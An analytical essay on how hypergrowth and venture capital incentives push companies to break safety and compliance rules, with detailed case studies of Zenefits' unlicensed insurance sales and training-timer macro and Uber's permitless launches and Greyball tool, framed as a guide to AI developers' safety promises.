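# How fast-growing companies come to break safety and compliance rules, and what this suggests about AI developers

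## Venture-funded growth and the rules it meets

Companies that grow very fast sometimes break the rules that apply to them. Hypergrowth, in which a company's customers, revenue or staff multiply within a year or two, strains its systems for licensing sales staff, testing products and checking customers. Authorities in the United States and Britain have documented such breaches in detail at seven companies: Zenefits, which sold health insurance to small employers; the ride-hailing company Uber; Cruise, which ran self-driving taxis; the app-based British banks Monzo and Starling; and Cerebral and Done, which prescribed stimulants online. Developers of artificial intelligence such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are now growing at a similar pace or faster. They are subject to some laws and to public safety promises that they wrote themselves. The older cases offer some guide to how well companies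 keep such promises when doing so could slow their growth.

Most of the seven companies raised venture capital, a form of finance that makes fast growth close to compulsory.

### How venture capital works

A venture capital firm raises a fund from pension funds, university endowments and other large institutions, and buys stakes in a few dozen young companies. It makes its money back when one of those companies is bought by another or lists on a stock exchange. The law professor Elizabeth Pollman (2024) explains in *Adventure Capital* that a fund usually runs for ten to twelve years, so a company that takes its money has roughly that long to become worth buying. The fund's managers collect an annual fee, typically 2 per cent of the fund, and "carried interest", typically 20 per cent of its profits, but they take no corresponding share of its losses.

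Venture investors fund a company in rounds, each large enough to last a year or two. To raise the next round, the company has to show that it has grown. Each round also sets a valuation for the whole company, based on the price investors pay for their stake. An investor who pays $20 million for 40 per cent of a company values it at $50 million.

Investors generally buy preferred shares, while founders and staff hold common shares. If the company is sold cheaply, the preferred shareholders get their money back first. In a $30 million sale, the investor above would take $20 million, leaving $10 million for everyone else. If the price is high, the investor converts to common shares and takes 40 per cent. The firm that leads a round usually also gets a board seat, which gives it a vote on large decisions, including who runs the company.

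Venture capital returns are unusually uneven. In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, the American law professors Broughman and Wansley (2023) cite figures that the investor Chris Dixon published in 2015 from one large institution's venture holdings. About 6 per cent of the investments produced about 60 per cent of the returns. The most successful funds in those data had more loss-making investments than other funds, and a few enormous winners. A company that grows steadily into a sound medium-sized business adds very little to such a fund's returns.

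### A worked example

In a fictional company, each salesperson needs a licence. A fund has paid $20 million for 40 per cent of the company, the founder owns another 40 per cent, and a hundred employees share the remaining 20 per cent. Under the slow plan, the company hires only as fast as licences arrive. Under the fast plan, new staff start selling on their first day without a licence, and the company either takes over its market before anyone stops it or collapses.

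| | Slow plan, within the rules | Fast plan, against the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $100 million, certain | 10% chance of $2 billion, otherwise nothing |
| Average sale price | $100 million | $200 million |
| Fund | $40 million | $80 million on average |
| Founder | $40 million | 10% chance of $800 million |
| Each employee | $200,000 | 10% chance of $4 million, otherwise no money and no job |
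| Customers' uncompensated losses | None | $150 million |

Suppose the fund owns the same stake in twenty such companies, at a total cost of $400 million. If all twenty follow the slow plan, the fund collects $800 million. If all twenty follow the fast plan, on average two succeed and the fund collects $1.6 billion. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, and a single success brings in as much as all twenty would under the slow plan. Switching from the slow plan to the fast one raises the managers' 20 per cent share of profits from $80 million to an average of about $250 million.

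The founder has only one company. Economists model caution about money by assuming that each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before. Broughman and Wansley use the square root of wealth, so with wealth in millions of dollars, the slow plan scores √40, about 6.3, and the fast plan scores a tenth of √800, about 2.8. The fast plan is therefore worth the same to the founder as a guaranteed $8 million. Employees, who would be the ones selling without a licence, are in much the same position with smaller sums. For the public, the fast plan creates $200 million of value on average and destroys $150 million, so its net value is $50 million less than the slow plan's.

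The fund gains from the fast plan when the chance of success exceeds 5 per cent, the public when it exceeds 12.5 per cent, and the founder when it exceeds about 22 per cent. The fund would therefore still favour the plan if a regulator cut the odds from 10 per cent to 6. At odds of 15 per cent, the founder would turn down a gamble from which the public would gain on average, which is the strongest argument investors have for urging founders to be bolder. The arithmetic assumes that the twenty companies succeed or fail independently, but a crackdown on a whole industry could make several fail at once.

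### Whether investors push founders towards breaking rules

Broughman and Wansley argue that venture capitalists want founders to take more risk than they would choose themselves, and have ways of getting them to take it. For about thirty years, most scholars had instead described venture capitalists as monitors, who sit on boards to make sure that founders work hard and do not waste money.

Preferred shares let investors get their money back first, so a founder may receive almost nothing from a modest sale and has less reason to aim for one. In Broughman and Wansley's example, a company is worth $33 million on average under a low-risk plan and $50 million under a high-risk plan. A cautious founder chooses the low-risk plan if the investor holds common shares, but the high-risk plan if the investor holds "participating" preferred shares, which return the original investment and then give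 the investor part of what remains.

The founder still carries a great deal of risk. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors reduce it through an unwritten bargain, letting founders sell some shares early, keep their jobs through a bad year, or move to a comfortable post if the company fails. In the example, selling $2 million of shares early raises the deal's risk-discounted value to the founder from about $14.7 million to $17.2 million. The bargain benefits founders and investors, but some of the risk falls on customers, junior staff and the public, who had no part in it.

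A risky plan is not necessarily illegal, so the argument must also explain why companies break rules. Broughman and Wansley do this by drawing on what investors recommend in public. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a venture capitalist, advises "blitzscaling", which means putting speed ahead of efficiency and letting some "fires burn" until they threaten the company's survival. His example is PayPal, which put off work on illegal transactions while its volumes were small. A missing licence is the kind of problem a company could put off in this way, because the threat it poses grows slowly. Other companies go further and practise "regulatory entrepreneurship", selling a product of doubtful legality in the hope that its customers will help to change the law. Uber and Airbnb grew enormously this way, but Aereo, which let people watch broadcast television over the internet, lost in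 the US Supreme Court in June 2014 and was bankrupt by November.

Some of the evidence that investors push founders to break rules is indirect. Broughman and Wansley acknowledge that they cannot observe what investors tell founders in private, so they infer it from public advice and from patterns common to many companies. Hoffman's advice also does not go as far as recommending crime. Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Venture Fraud*, collected 614 cases of alleged fraud at American venture-backed companies founded since 2000. They found more fraud where contracts gave investors a larger first claim on the proceeds of a sale. This is consistent with the idea that such terms tempt founders to gamble, but it is a correlation, and fraud is only one kind of rule-breaking.

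Founders may not be as reluctant to take risks as the theory supposes. Investors can look for founders who enjoy risk, as earlier scholars assumed they did. Broughman and Wansley reply, plausibly, that this would exclude too many promising companies. But when a founder is already eager to cut corners, their theory does more to explain why investors don't object than why the founder cuts corners.

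Pollman is more cautious, and leaves open whether start-ups cause more harm than other companies and whether the law should step in. *Adventure Capital* describes how American law came to let private companies operate with little disclosure, no public share price and few outside checks. One of Pollman's examples is OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company might one day make decisions that stock-market investors "would view very strangely". Pollman thinks this freedom suits experimental companies and has done a great deal of good. Pollman also lists serious harm to customers, at the blood-testing company Theranos and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX among others, but points out that old companies and listed ones cause harm too.

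### What investors stand to lose

An obvious objection to Broughman and Wansley is that investors also suffer when regulators catch one of their companies. Their shares lose value, and others become less willing to deal with them. In *Disciplining delegated monitors*, Tian, Udell and Yu (2016) found that venture firms that had failed to prevent fraud at companies they took public later had worse relationships with their own backers, other venture firms and the banks that manage listings. Atanasov, Ivanov and Litvak found that venture capitalists who had been sued fared worst, though those suits concerned the investors' own conduct.

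Epstein's *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation* reports that about a quarter of active venture firms faced at least one lawsuit between 2014 and 2025. Some of these lawsuits have little to do with misconduct, since plaintiffs sue investors when a failed start-up has no money to pay them.

In the worked example, the fund loses its entire $20 million nine times in ten and still prefers the fast plan, so the financial loss does not refute the argument. Damage to the fund's reputation is a better objection, but the damage would have to be large. The fast plan is worth an extra $40 million to the fund on average, so each failure would have to cost it about $44 million in future business, more than twice what it invested, before the slow plan looked better. Tian and colleagues show that this kind of cost exists, but not that it is anywhere near that large.

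Their evidence is also old. Dyck and colleagues point out that Tian's data stop in 2005 and Atanasov's in 2007, before investors began competing to appear friendly to founders. Dyck and colleagues also found that founders accused of fraud went on to start as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders with clean records. This finding concerns founders rather than their backers, but it suggests that recent investors attach little weight to a scandal. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025) suggests that investors may also miss the warning signs because each one wants to invest quickly and stay on good terms with founders, and so relies on checks it assumes others have made.

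On balance the reply weakens the claim that investors have nothing to fear, and leaves most of the incentive standing.

### The duties at stake

Five kinds of duty recur, and fast growth makes each harder to meet in a different way. Some work, such as selling insurance or carrying passengers, requires a licence before it starts. A company that hires a hundred sellers may need a hundred licences, and more if they sell in several states. Mandatory training takes a fixed number of hours, which extra money cannot shorten. Safety testing means finding out how a product fails before the public depends on it, so it almost inevitably delays a launch. Banks must check who their customers are and watch accounts for signs of crime, and that work increases with every new account. Companies must also be truthful in what they tell investors and what they tell officials, for instance after an accident.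 American law against securities fraud applies to private companies as well as listed ones.

Companies meet these duties through controls, which are procedures or software that enforce a rule, such as a block on sales by unlicensed staff. The employees who make sure the company follows the rules are its compliance function. If a bank's customers increase tenfold while its compliance staff only doubles, each compliance employee has five times as many customers to watch, even if nobody decided to neglect anything.

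A company can stop meeting a duty in three ways. The first is deliberate evasion, where people who know the rule get around it on purpose, perhaps with software that defeats a control or a false statement to an inspector. The second is that controls fall behind growth. The company means to comply, or at least has not decided otherwise, but its systems and staff can no longer do the work. Both are forms of circumvention, which means getting around a duty that still applies, whether by a tool, a practice or neglect. The third is open revision, where the company gets the rule changed or publicly rewrites its own promise, so the old duty no longer binds it.

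The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Fines and prosecutions may deter evasion, but they do little to help an understaffed compliance team, which needs more people, better systems or a limit on new customers. Neither remedy addresses a company that publicly amends its own promise, which raises the question of who else should have a say in the change.

Some real cases move from one route to another. A backlog that managers knowingly leave alone comes close to evasion. A regulatory entrepreneur evades the law until the law changes, after which its business is lawful.

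### What official findings leave out

A regulator, prosecutor or court has put at least part of each of the seven companies' stories on record, so the central facts do not depend on rumour or a rival's complaint. But selecting cases this way skews the sample. It leaves out companies that broke rules and escaped notice, companies that grew just as fast and complied, and companies that complied and went under because a less scrupulous competitor beat them. The seven cases can therefore show how rule-breaking happens, but not how often, or that growth caused it.

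Dyck and colleagues found detected fraud, broadly defined, at 1.85 per cent of American venture-backed companies that had raised at least $10 million. In an earlier draft of *Venture Fraud* (2026), they warned that undetected fraud is probably a bigger problem in private companies than in listed ones, because fewer outsiders are watching. They therefore compared newly listed companies, which all face intense scrutiny. Venture-backed companies were 4.4 percentage points more likely than others to face a shareholder class action within two years of listing, a gap equal to 54 per cent of the average rate. The researchers counted only cases that involved deception, so their data include no comparable figure for missing licences, skipped training or neglected customer checks.

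Official findings have their own bias too. Many come from settlements in which both sides negotiate the wording, and the findings tend to establish what a company did more firmly than who decided to do it or why.

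## Zenefits: selling insurance without licences

The fullest official account of what happened at Zenefits is a settlement order that America's securities regulator, the SEC (2017), issued on 26 October 2017. The SEC found that the company and its former chief executive, Parker Conrad, had misled investors about whether Zenefits obeyed insurance law. Both accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. The order covers two breaches. Conrad wrote a small program, known in the company as "the macro", that helped staff skip part of a compulsory training course. Separately, and on a far larger scale, staff sold insurance without the licences they needed.

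### Free software, paid for by insurance

Conrad and Laks Srini founded Zenefits in San Francisco in 2013. The company gave small businesses free software for managing payroll, staff records and benefits, then tried to persuade them to make Zenefits their insurance broker. When a business agreed, its health insurer paid Zenefits a monthly commission. Until mid-2015 these commissions supplied more than 90 per cent of revenue, so Zenefits depended on work that requires a licence in every American state.

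Zenefits needed salespeople to sign up customers, so it could grow about as fast as it could hire them. In an on-stage interview in February 2015, Conrad described how the company had set its target for 2014. SaaStr, which runs conferences for software companies, published the interview in full. Conrad had planned to go from 2 salespeople to 20, and from $1 million to $10 million in annual recurring revenue (what current customers would bring in over a year). Lars Dalgaard, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had just invested, called this small-time and said Zenefits should have 100 salespeople by the end of the year.

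Conrad and the head of sales then worked out what it would take to reach $20 million. The head of marketing called the idea crazy. Conrad told colleagues to treat it as a thought exercise, but about a month later he was telling investors that $20 million was the goal. Zenefits reached it. By the time of the interview, the company had about 95 salespeople, and its staff had grown from about 50 to more than 600 in a little over a year. By mid-2015 it had almost 1,500 employees.

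Broughman and Wansley had to infer what investors tell founders in private. Here a founder repeated it to an audience, as a success story.

### The macro

California requires anyone who wants to sell health insurance to spend 52 hours in an approved course, pass an exam, and certify under penalty of perjury that they completed the required study. Zenefits sent its new staff to an outside company's online course, which counted their hours with a timer.

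The course logged people out if they stopped using it. Some Zenefits staff finished the material early and kept clicking in the browser to stay logged in until the timer reached 52 hours, a former employee said in Business Insider's *LIES, BOOZE, AND BILLIONS*. Conrad's macro kept the user logged in and the timer running even when nobody was at the computer. Users still had to click through the pages and quizzes themselves. Former employees said in BuzzFeed News' *How Zenefits Crashed Back Down To Earth* that the quizzes were easy to get through, because anyone who guessed wrong could pick the right answer and continue.

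Conrad wrote the macro for his own use. In June 2013 he sent it to several employees, including the vice president of sales and a person who later ran account management, the department that looked after existing customers. They and their subordinates then routinely sent it to new staff. By mid-2015 about 100 employees had received emailed instructions for using it, and managers helped repair it when it broke. In a 2014 email obtained by BuzzFeed News, one manager wrote that the instructions were better discussed by phone, so that manager seems to have thought them too sensitive to put in writing.

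Some of the facts favour Conrad. Staff still had to pass the licensing exam, which the macro did not affect. Conrad himself spent more than 52 hours studying for it, but with other materials. The SEC specified that the macro enabled people to study for less time than the law required but did not cause them to. A lawyer for David Sacks, Conrad's successor, told BuzzFeed News that Conrad wrote the macro because he thought 52 hours was too long. He may have been right, since an exam measures what someone has learned better than a timer does.

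This defence is weaker for the people who received the macro. The pass mark was 60 per cent, and former employees told BuzzFeed News that managers gave high fives to people who barely reached it, with the slogan "D for done". New staff also bore a legal risk they had not created, because they certified under penalty of perjury that they had done the hours.

Conrad had given the macro to several people, but in the summer of 2014 he told only the vice president of sales that staff should stop using it. Neither of them passed this on, and nobody disabled the program on the company's network. Many new account managers continued to receive it until late 2015, though some may have received a tool that no longer worked, since the SEC could establish only that it worked with the course until at least late 2014.

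### Selling without a licence

American states license individual sellers as well as brokerages. A Zenefits employee who sold insurance needed a "resident" licence from the state where they lived, in practice California or Arizona, and a "non-resident" licence for every other state where they had customers. Zenefits broke both requirements.

From February 2014, most of Zenefits' job offers required the new employee to get a resident licence before the first day of work. The company did not always enforce this, and some people started before they had taken the exam. Others had passed but talked to customers during the weeks or months it took the state to run background checks. Conrad knew about this second group and let the practice continue. One former saleswoman told BuzzFeed News that she failed the exam three times in a row and kept working, looking up customers' questions on Google while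 they waited on the phone. Another employee, who had no licence in any state, closed deals with at least 27 companies between February and June 2015.

Non-resident licences were much easier to get. They required a form, a fee and, in a few states, another background check, but no further exam. One Zenefits manager told salespeople in an email that an application took less than ten minutes. Yet Zenefits was selling in all 50 states by the start of 2014 and did not require non-resident licences until January 2015. Fast growth does little to explain this, because the licences were quick and inexpensive to get.

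Zenefits told BuzzFeed News that it had at first copied small independent brokerages, where each broker is licensed in their home state and the firm registers in every state, and that it changed course when regulators objected. A former salesperson told Business Insider that the company assured some new staff that they could work under the "umbrella license" of Conrad, who was licensed in all 50 states. No such arrangement existed in law, and the SEC found that the practice broke the rules of every state where Zenefits operated.

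Zenefits was slow to get its salespeople licensed. In January 2015 Conrad divided the sales force into territories and told salespeople to get a licence for each state in theirs, but the company had no system for checking that they did. In March the insurance regulator in Washington State opened an investigation. On 2 April Zenefits sent urgent emails to everyone who had closed a sale there without reporting a licence, and 22 employees obtained Washington licences the following Monday.

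Zenefits did not install an effective control until June 2015, when it added a feature to its sales software that stopped salespeople from closing deals in states where they had no licence. It still let people who had passed the exam and were waiting for a licence close deals if their manager was on the call. A former deputy insurance commissioner of California told BuzzFeed News that this arrangement probably did not comply with the law. Until December, company policy did not require account managers, who sold renewals and new policies to existing customers, to have non-resident licences.

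Zenefits later had an accounting firm review its sales from January 2014 to November 2015. The company estimated that employees who may have lacked the right licence had sold about a quarter of its policies in California, nearly 2,000 of just over 8,000. The proportion was far higher in Washington, where almost every seller was from out of state. BuzzFeed News' *80% Of Zenefits Deals In Washington State Done By Unlicensed Brokers* reported that unlicensed brokers sold 110 of 132 policies there, or 83 per cent, between November 2013 and August 2015.

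The macro was plainly deliberate evasion. It is less clear whether the unlicensed selling was deliberate. The SEC wrote that the company's licensing controls "did not keep pace with its rapid growth", which suggests an oversight. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Settlement Order* (2016) was harsher, finding 532 cases in which Zenefits "knowingly permitted" unlicensed people to sell. Both documents are settlements, but Virginia's wording fits the SEC's facts better. Conrad knew before January 2015 that the company did not require non-resident licences, and knew that some staff were talking to customers before their resident licences arrived. Growth may have caused the problem, but management knew about it for many months before fixing it.

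### What investors asked, and what they heard

Zenefits raised about $66.5 million in June 2014 and about $500 million in May 2015, the second time at a $4.5 billion valuation. In the contract for each round, the company stated that, to its knowledge, it was not breaking any law in a way that would seriously damage its business. It told the 2014 investors nothing about licensing problems.

Zenefits told the 2015 investors more, disclosing open investigations in New York and Washington and saying that some staff "may have" sold insurance in states where they did not yet hold a licence. The SEC judged the words "may have" misleading because the company knew that staff had done so. A month earlier, while preparing its answers to the Washington regulator, Zenefits had found that several salespeople had done business in that state without a licence.

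One investor did ask how many employees had lacked licences, for how long, and what the penalties might be. Zenefits replied that it was "above 90% compliance" and that past violations might lead to penalties of $5,000 to $10,000. Conrad did not know about this conversation. State regulators eventually imposed more than $11 million in penalties through at least 40 settlements. The average was roughly $275,000 per settlement, so the estimate was far too low even if it referred to a single state.

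The SEC's account does not mention any investor asking for proof of the 90 per cent figure, although a partial check would have been easy. BuzzFeed News produced its Washington numbers by taking a list of policies and sellers that Zenefits had given the regulator and looking up each name in the state's licence database. An investor about to put in tens of millions of dollars could have asked for a similar list. That check might have found a smaller unlicensed share than BuzzFeed's 83 per cent, since many salespeople had rushed to get licences in April. But in May 2015 Zenefits still did not require account managers to hold non-resident licences, which makes "above 90%" hard to believe. The macro would have been much harder to discover, and none of the investors knew about it. The SEC thought it might have worried them, both because it was a way of getting round the rules and because Conrad's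 part in it raised questions about management's integrity.

Demand for shares in the 2015 round was so strong that one investment firm could not buy as many as it wanted from the company, so in June it bought some directly from Conrad and Srini. Broughman and Wansley argue that early sales like this make founders more willing to gamble. By the time Conrad left Zenefits, he had made more than $10 million from selling shares, according to Business Insider's *Zenefits founder Parker Conrad will pay $500,000 to settle SEC charges*.

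The targets had meanwhile become enormous. Fundraising documents described by Insurance Journal (2016) forecast annual recurring revenue of $127 million for 2015 and $3.26 billion for 2019. The actual figure for 2015 was a little over $60 million. A source told BuzzFeed News that by the summer of 2015 Dalgaard had reversed his advice and was urging Conrad to stop hiring, commission audits and enlarge the board, and that Conrad resisted all of this. The source was anonymous and the account makes the investor look good, so it deserves some caution.

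Pressure from investors explains only part of the case. Conrad began circulating the macro in June 2013, more than six months before Andreessen Horowitz invested, and Dalgaard reportedly demanded more salespeople, not unlicensed ones. But a plan for 100 salespeople instead of 20 meant many more people needed licences, and the company had no reliable way to check whether anyone held one.

### Discovery and the change of leadership

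In November 2015 Zenefits learned that the BuzzFeed News investigation of its licensing was about to appear, and told insurance regulators across the country that it had found violations. The company later received credit for reporting itself, though Washington's regulator had by then been investigating for eight months. The California Department of Insurance had also opened an inquiry after receiving complaints, according to its *Insurance commissioner's enforcement action against Zenefits results in multi-million dollar penalty* (2016).

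During the internal review that followed, a senior executive in account management told the company's lawyers about the macro. On 8 February 2016 Zenefits announced that Conrad had resigned and that Sacks, its chief operating officer, would replace him. BuzzFeed News reported that the board had forced Conrad out at an emergency meeting. Zenefits had sold insurance for about three years without a chief compliance officer. It appointed its first on the day of the announcement, according to Insurance Journal's *CEO Exits As Tech Startup Broker Zenefits Confronts Culture, Compliance Bugs* (2016).

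How much Sacks knew is still disputed. An outside law firm hired by Zenefits cleared him and put most of the blame on Conrad, according to HR Dive. But after joining in December 2014, Sacks ran operations, which included account management. That department still had significant licensing problems at the end of 2015, after the sales department had largely fixed its own. A Zenefits representative told Business Insider that Sacks had "limited knowledge" of licensing issues before November 2015 and understood that others were dealing with them. Fortune (2016) noted that the law firm's report did little to explain how the problems had gone unnoticed for so long. Conrad and Sacks were still trading insults online in July 2024 (Confino, 2024, *A post about Kamala Harris pushed a long-simmering feud between tech execs*).

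### Penalties, valuation and reforms

California imposed the largest state penalty, $7 million, and suspended half of it. The California Department of Insurance's *Stipulation and Waiver* (2016) assigned $3 million to unlicensed selling and $4 million to the macro. The department apparently considered deliberate evasion more serious, since the macro drew the larger penalty although it went to only about 100 employees, while unlicensed selling may have affected nearly 2,000 policies in the state. New York fined Zenefits $1.2 million, and Virginia imposed a penalty of $106,400, or $200 for each unlicensed sale.

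The SEC fined Zenefits $450,000, taking account of its finances, its cooperation and the reforms it had already made. Conrad paid about $534,000, of which $350,000 was money the SEC required him to give up and the rest was a penalty and interest. The SEC found both of them negligent, meaning they had failed to take reasonable care over what they told investors, but it did not find that they had set out to deceive anyone.

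Investors privately negotiated a much larger settlement. In June 2016 they gave up their legal claims over the macro in return for a bigger share of the company. They swapped their preferred shares for new ones that converted into more common shares, which reduced the stakes of the other common shareholders, whether or not they had anything to do with the macro. The deal implied a valuation of about $2 billion, down 56 per cent from $4.5 billion a year earlier. Conrad's holding lost about $67 million in value, more than a hundred times what he later paid the SEC.

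Rule-breaking accounts for only part of the fall in value. BuzzFeed News reported that the mutual fund company Fidelity, which had bought shares in May 2015, had marked them down by 48 per cent by the end of September. At that time Zenefits was missing its revenue targets, and the public did not yet know about the unlicensed sales or the macro.

Zenefits made substantial reforms. It reconstituted its board, replaced its head of sales and created a compliance team with 12 posts. It also required all its licensed sellers to take a further 52 hours of courses, including 12 hours on ethics. The macro had helped people avoid the same number of hours. The accounting firm PwC tested the new licensing controls in 2016 and found that they worked. Zenefits gave the software away for other companies to use. California Department of Insurance officials were to examine the company again after two years.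 If licensing violations then amounted to 1 per cent or more of the policies it had issued in the state, Zenefits would owe the suspended $1.5 million of its licensing penalty.

Zenefits' growth had begun to slow while Conrad was still in charge, according to Carrier Management (2016), and better controls did not restore it. Fortune's *More Trouble For Zenefits Over Unlicensed Insurance Sales* (2017) reported that the company announced 430 job cuts in February 2017, leaving about 500 employees, a third as many as a year earlier. TriNet, another provider of human resources services, bought Zenefits in 2022.

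Conrad announced a new human resources software company, Rippling, in March 2017, seven months before the SEC settlement. It raised venture capital from investors including Kleiner Perkins, consistent with Dyck and colleagues' finding about founders accused of fraud. In Kleiner Perkins' article *Rippling*, Conrad said of Zenefits that "there's another side to the story" and that he had been unable to tell it at the time. In May 2018 he surrendered his California insurance licence and agreed to pay $66,000 towards the state's costs, Insurance Journal (2018) reported. The California settlement bars him from selling insurance in the state, or managing anyone who does, unless he obtains a new licence.

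## Uber: entering cities without permits and hiding from inspectors

Unlike Zenefits, which never openly disputed the licensing rules it broke, Uber argued publicly that taxi rules were out of date, and many cities changed them. Uber also used a secret program, Greyball, to keep inspectors from catching its drivers. The reasons that might justify its public campaigns do not obviously justify Greyball.

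### Launching first

Uber's app matches passengers with nearby drivers, and the company takes a share of each fare. Its black car service followed the ordinary limousine rules and caused little trouble. But UberX let almost anyone with a car in good condition carry paying passengers after a basic background check.

*Super Pumped*, a history of Uber by the reporter Mike Isaac, describes how the company opened in a new city. Someone from headquarters hired a local manager, often someone in their twenties with little professional experience. The manager spent weeks advertising for drivers on Craigslist, with offers such as $500 in cash for a first UberX ride, while Uber sent potential passengers coupons for free rides. Drivers were soon picking up passengers faster than officials could keep track. Mark MacGann, a former Uber lobbyist, described the approach in The New York Review of Books as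 "Don't ask for permission, just launch, hustle." By the end of 2014, Uber had expanded to more than 50 countries and was worth about $40 billion, according to MPR News' *As Uber expands, it asks cities for forgiveness instead of permission* (2014).

When officials objected, Uber used its passengers to put pressure on them. After Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company to stop operating, Uber sent its users there the contact details of the official involved. Hundreds of angry emails arrived within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave the drivers alone. In New York, where Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to cap the number of drivers, Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app. Anyone who pressed it saw a 25-minute wait for a car and a link to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000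 emails in five days and dropped the plan, at least for a time.

### Changing the law as a business plan

Both episodes appear in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2016), in which the law professors Barry and Pollman named this strategy. In their account, regulatory entrepreneurship differs from ordinary lobbying because changing the law is part of the business plan from the start. Most corporate lobbying protects a business that is already legal. American carmakers, for example, have long fought fuel-efficiency rules, but they were not founded on a plan to change the law.

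Barry and Pollman describe three tactics. A company starts operating where the law is unclear or prohibits its service. It tries to grow "too big to ban" before officials can respond. Then it mobilises its users as a political force. The first tactic is easier for a company with new technology, which can claim that lawmakers never had its kind of service in mind. Barry and Pollman think such companies are not primarily concerned with whether this reading of the law is correct.

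Growing too big to ban can be expensive. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, Uber cut fares by 25 per cent and made up the difference to its drivers. Suppose a ride had cost $20, of which Uber kept its usual 20 per cent and the driver got $16. After the cut the passenger paid $15, the driver still got $16, and Uber lost a dollar. In return it gained passengers who would complain if a politician tried to take the service away. A regulatory entrepreneur can therefore improve its odds of surviving a crackdown by growing before it comes. The venture capital arithmetic treated those odds as fixed. If the company waits for a permit, it forgoes political strength as well as revenue.

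Barry and Pollman also point out that a company is just as well off if officials reliably promise not to enforce the law as it would be if the law changed.

### Two weeks in Portland

Uber launched UberX in Portland, Oregon, at 5 p.m. on Friday 5 December 2014, without waiting for officials to finish revising the city's taxi policy. David Plouffe, a political strategist who had helped Barack Obama win the presidency and now worked for Uber, had called City Hall the day before. A mayoral aide told Willamette Week that the company had "completely, utterly blindsided" the city (*Uber, Defying City Hall, Launches Its Service in Portland Today*). Uber's regional manager said she did not think the company was going against the city's wishes (HeraldNet, *Uber launches in Portland without city OK*), but Steve Novick, the commissioner in charge of transportation, said it was breaking a law against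 unlicensed taxis.

That evening, enforcement officers posed as passengers. If a driver picked them up, they planned to issue a fine of thousands of dollars and threaten to impound the car. One officer waited outside a concert hall and booked four rides in half an hour, but the driver cancelled each one. The officer described this in a sworn statement, which the city filed in court that month in a lawsuit against Uber. To settle the immediate dispute, Uber agreed to stop operating in Portland on 21 December.

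The city did not learn why the rides had failed until 3 March 2017, when The New York Times' *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* revealed Greyball. Greyball was part of a larger program called VTOS, short for "violation of terms of service", which Uber had created to shut out people it believed were misusing or targeting its service. Staff then used it on officials. According to Fortune, Uber identified them by watching how people behaved in the app, tracing payment cards to institutions connected with the police, and drawing digital boundaries around government offices. People whose accounts were tagged might see "ghost cars" that did not exist, or no cars at all, and any ride they did manage to book could be cancelled.

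Uber used these methods in Boston and Las Vegas as well as Portland, and in countries including France, Australia, China and South Korea. On 8 March, five days after the Times report, Uber's chief security officer said the company would stop using Greyball against officials.

### What the city could establish

Portland began its own inquiry that month. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, at least 16 of them belonging to government officials. Between 5 and 19 December 2014, Uber refused 29 ride requests from these accounts. Only three of the tagged people had tried to get a ride, and 26 of the 29 requests came from one account, according to the Portland Mercury. The tags stayed in place until 24 April 2015, the day Uber received a permit.

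These figures came from Uber, which answered only some of the city's questions. For the period after April 2015, the bureau could check without relying on the company. Its officers inspected some drivers by hailing them through the app and others by walking up to them in a waiting area at the airport. Drivers hailed through the app did not do noticeably better, as they should have if Uber had been sending its best drivers to known inspectors. This is better evidence than a written assurance, though the bureau warned that it could not prove Uber had stopped using such tools.

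The bureau also wrote to 60 other American agencies that regulated ride-hailing. Of the 17 that replied, seven had suspected a company of using software to obstruct them and four said they had evidence of it. Too few agencies replied to establish how common the practice was, and the bureau did not ask specifically about Uber.

Lyft, Uber's main competitor, told Portland that it had never used anything like Greyball, and the bureau knew of no evidence to the contrary. But in 2014 New York's attorney general accused Lyft in court of ignoring warnings from three agencies and starting to operate in defiance of the law. If Lyft's denial in Portland is true, a company could pursue the same aggressive strategy as Uber without deceiving inspectors. The comparison is imperfect because the bureau described no unlicensed launch by Lyft in Portland, so Lyft may have had less to hide there.

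### Approved by the general counsel

Uber's general counsel, its most senior lawyer, approved Greyball. The tool went through the kind of review meant to catch rule-breaking, unlike the macro that Zenefits staff passed around by email.

The bureau did not establish what Uber had asked the lawyer. The lawyer may have considered only a tool for refusing rides to people who break the terms of service, which sounds unobjectionable. In that case, the review failed because nobody repeated it when staff turned the tool on inspectors, and a company can guard against this by reviewing a tool again whenever its use changes. If the lawyer knew about the inspectors, the failure was worse, because legal approval would have reassured any employee who had doubts. Guarding against that requires a reviewer who can take an objection to someone other than the chief executive.

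### How far the defence goes

Uber had a good argument about taxi rules. Many cities limited the number of taxis and fixed fares by formula. These restrictions are worth a great deal to each taxi owner and cost each passenger a little, so owners lobby to keep them and passengers rarely bother to resist. Barry and Pollman think a company that makes it easy for passengers to be heard can help correct this imbalance. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) goes further and treats some lawbreaking by regulatory entrepreneurs as an overlooked opportunity for democratic feedback.

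Portland fits this argument fairly well. More than 7,000 people signed Uber's petition in the first four hours. Four months after Uber left, the city let it return under a pilot scheme. The city adopted permanent rules in December 2015 and expected taxis and ride-hailing companies to provide a combined total of nearly seven million rides in 2017. Officials probably would not have moved as quickly without the pressure.

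The defence has limits even as a defence of launching without a permit. Uber's petitions measured what its users wanted, but people who might be hit by an uninsured driver had no similar way to give their views. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) recommends that regulators be neutral by default between established companies and innovators. That principle counts against rules designed to protect taxis, but also against letting one company ignore rules that its competitors still have to follow. Barry and Pollman themselves warn that regulatory entrepreneurs will generally use their political power for their own benefit, whether or not society gains.

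None of this justifies Greyball. Uber's public campaigns left officials to choose whether to enforce the law, change it or leave the company alone, and in Virginia a state official openly chose to leave the drivers alone. In Portland, Uber avoided penalties by making enforcement fail, and the officials who might have decided to tolerate its drivers did not know this was happening.

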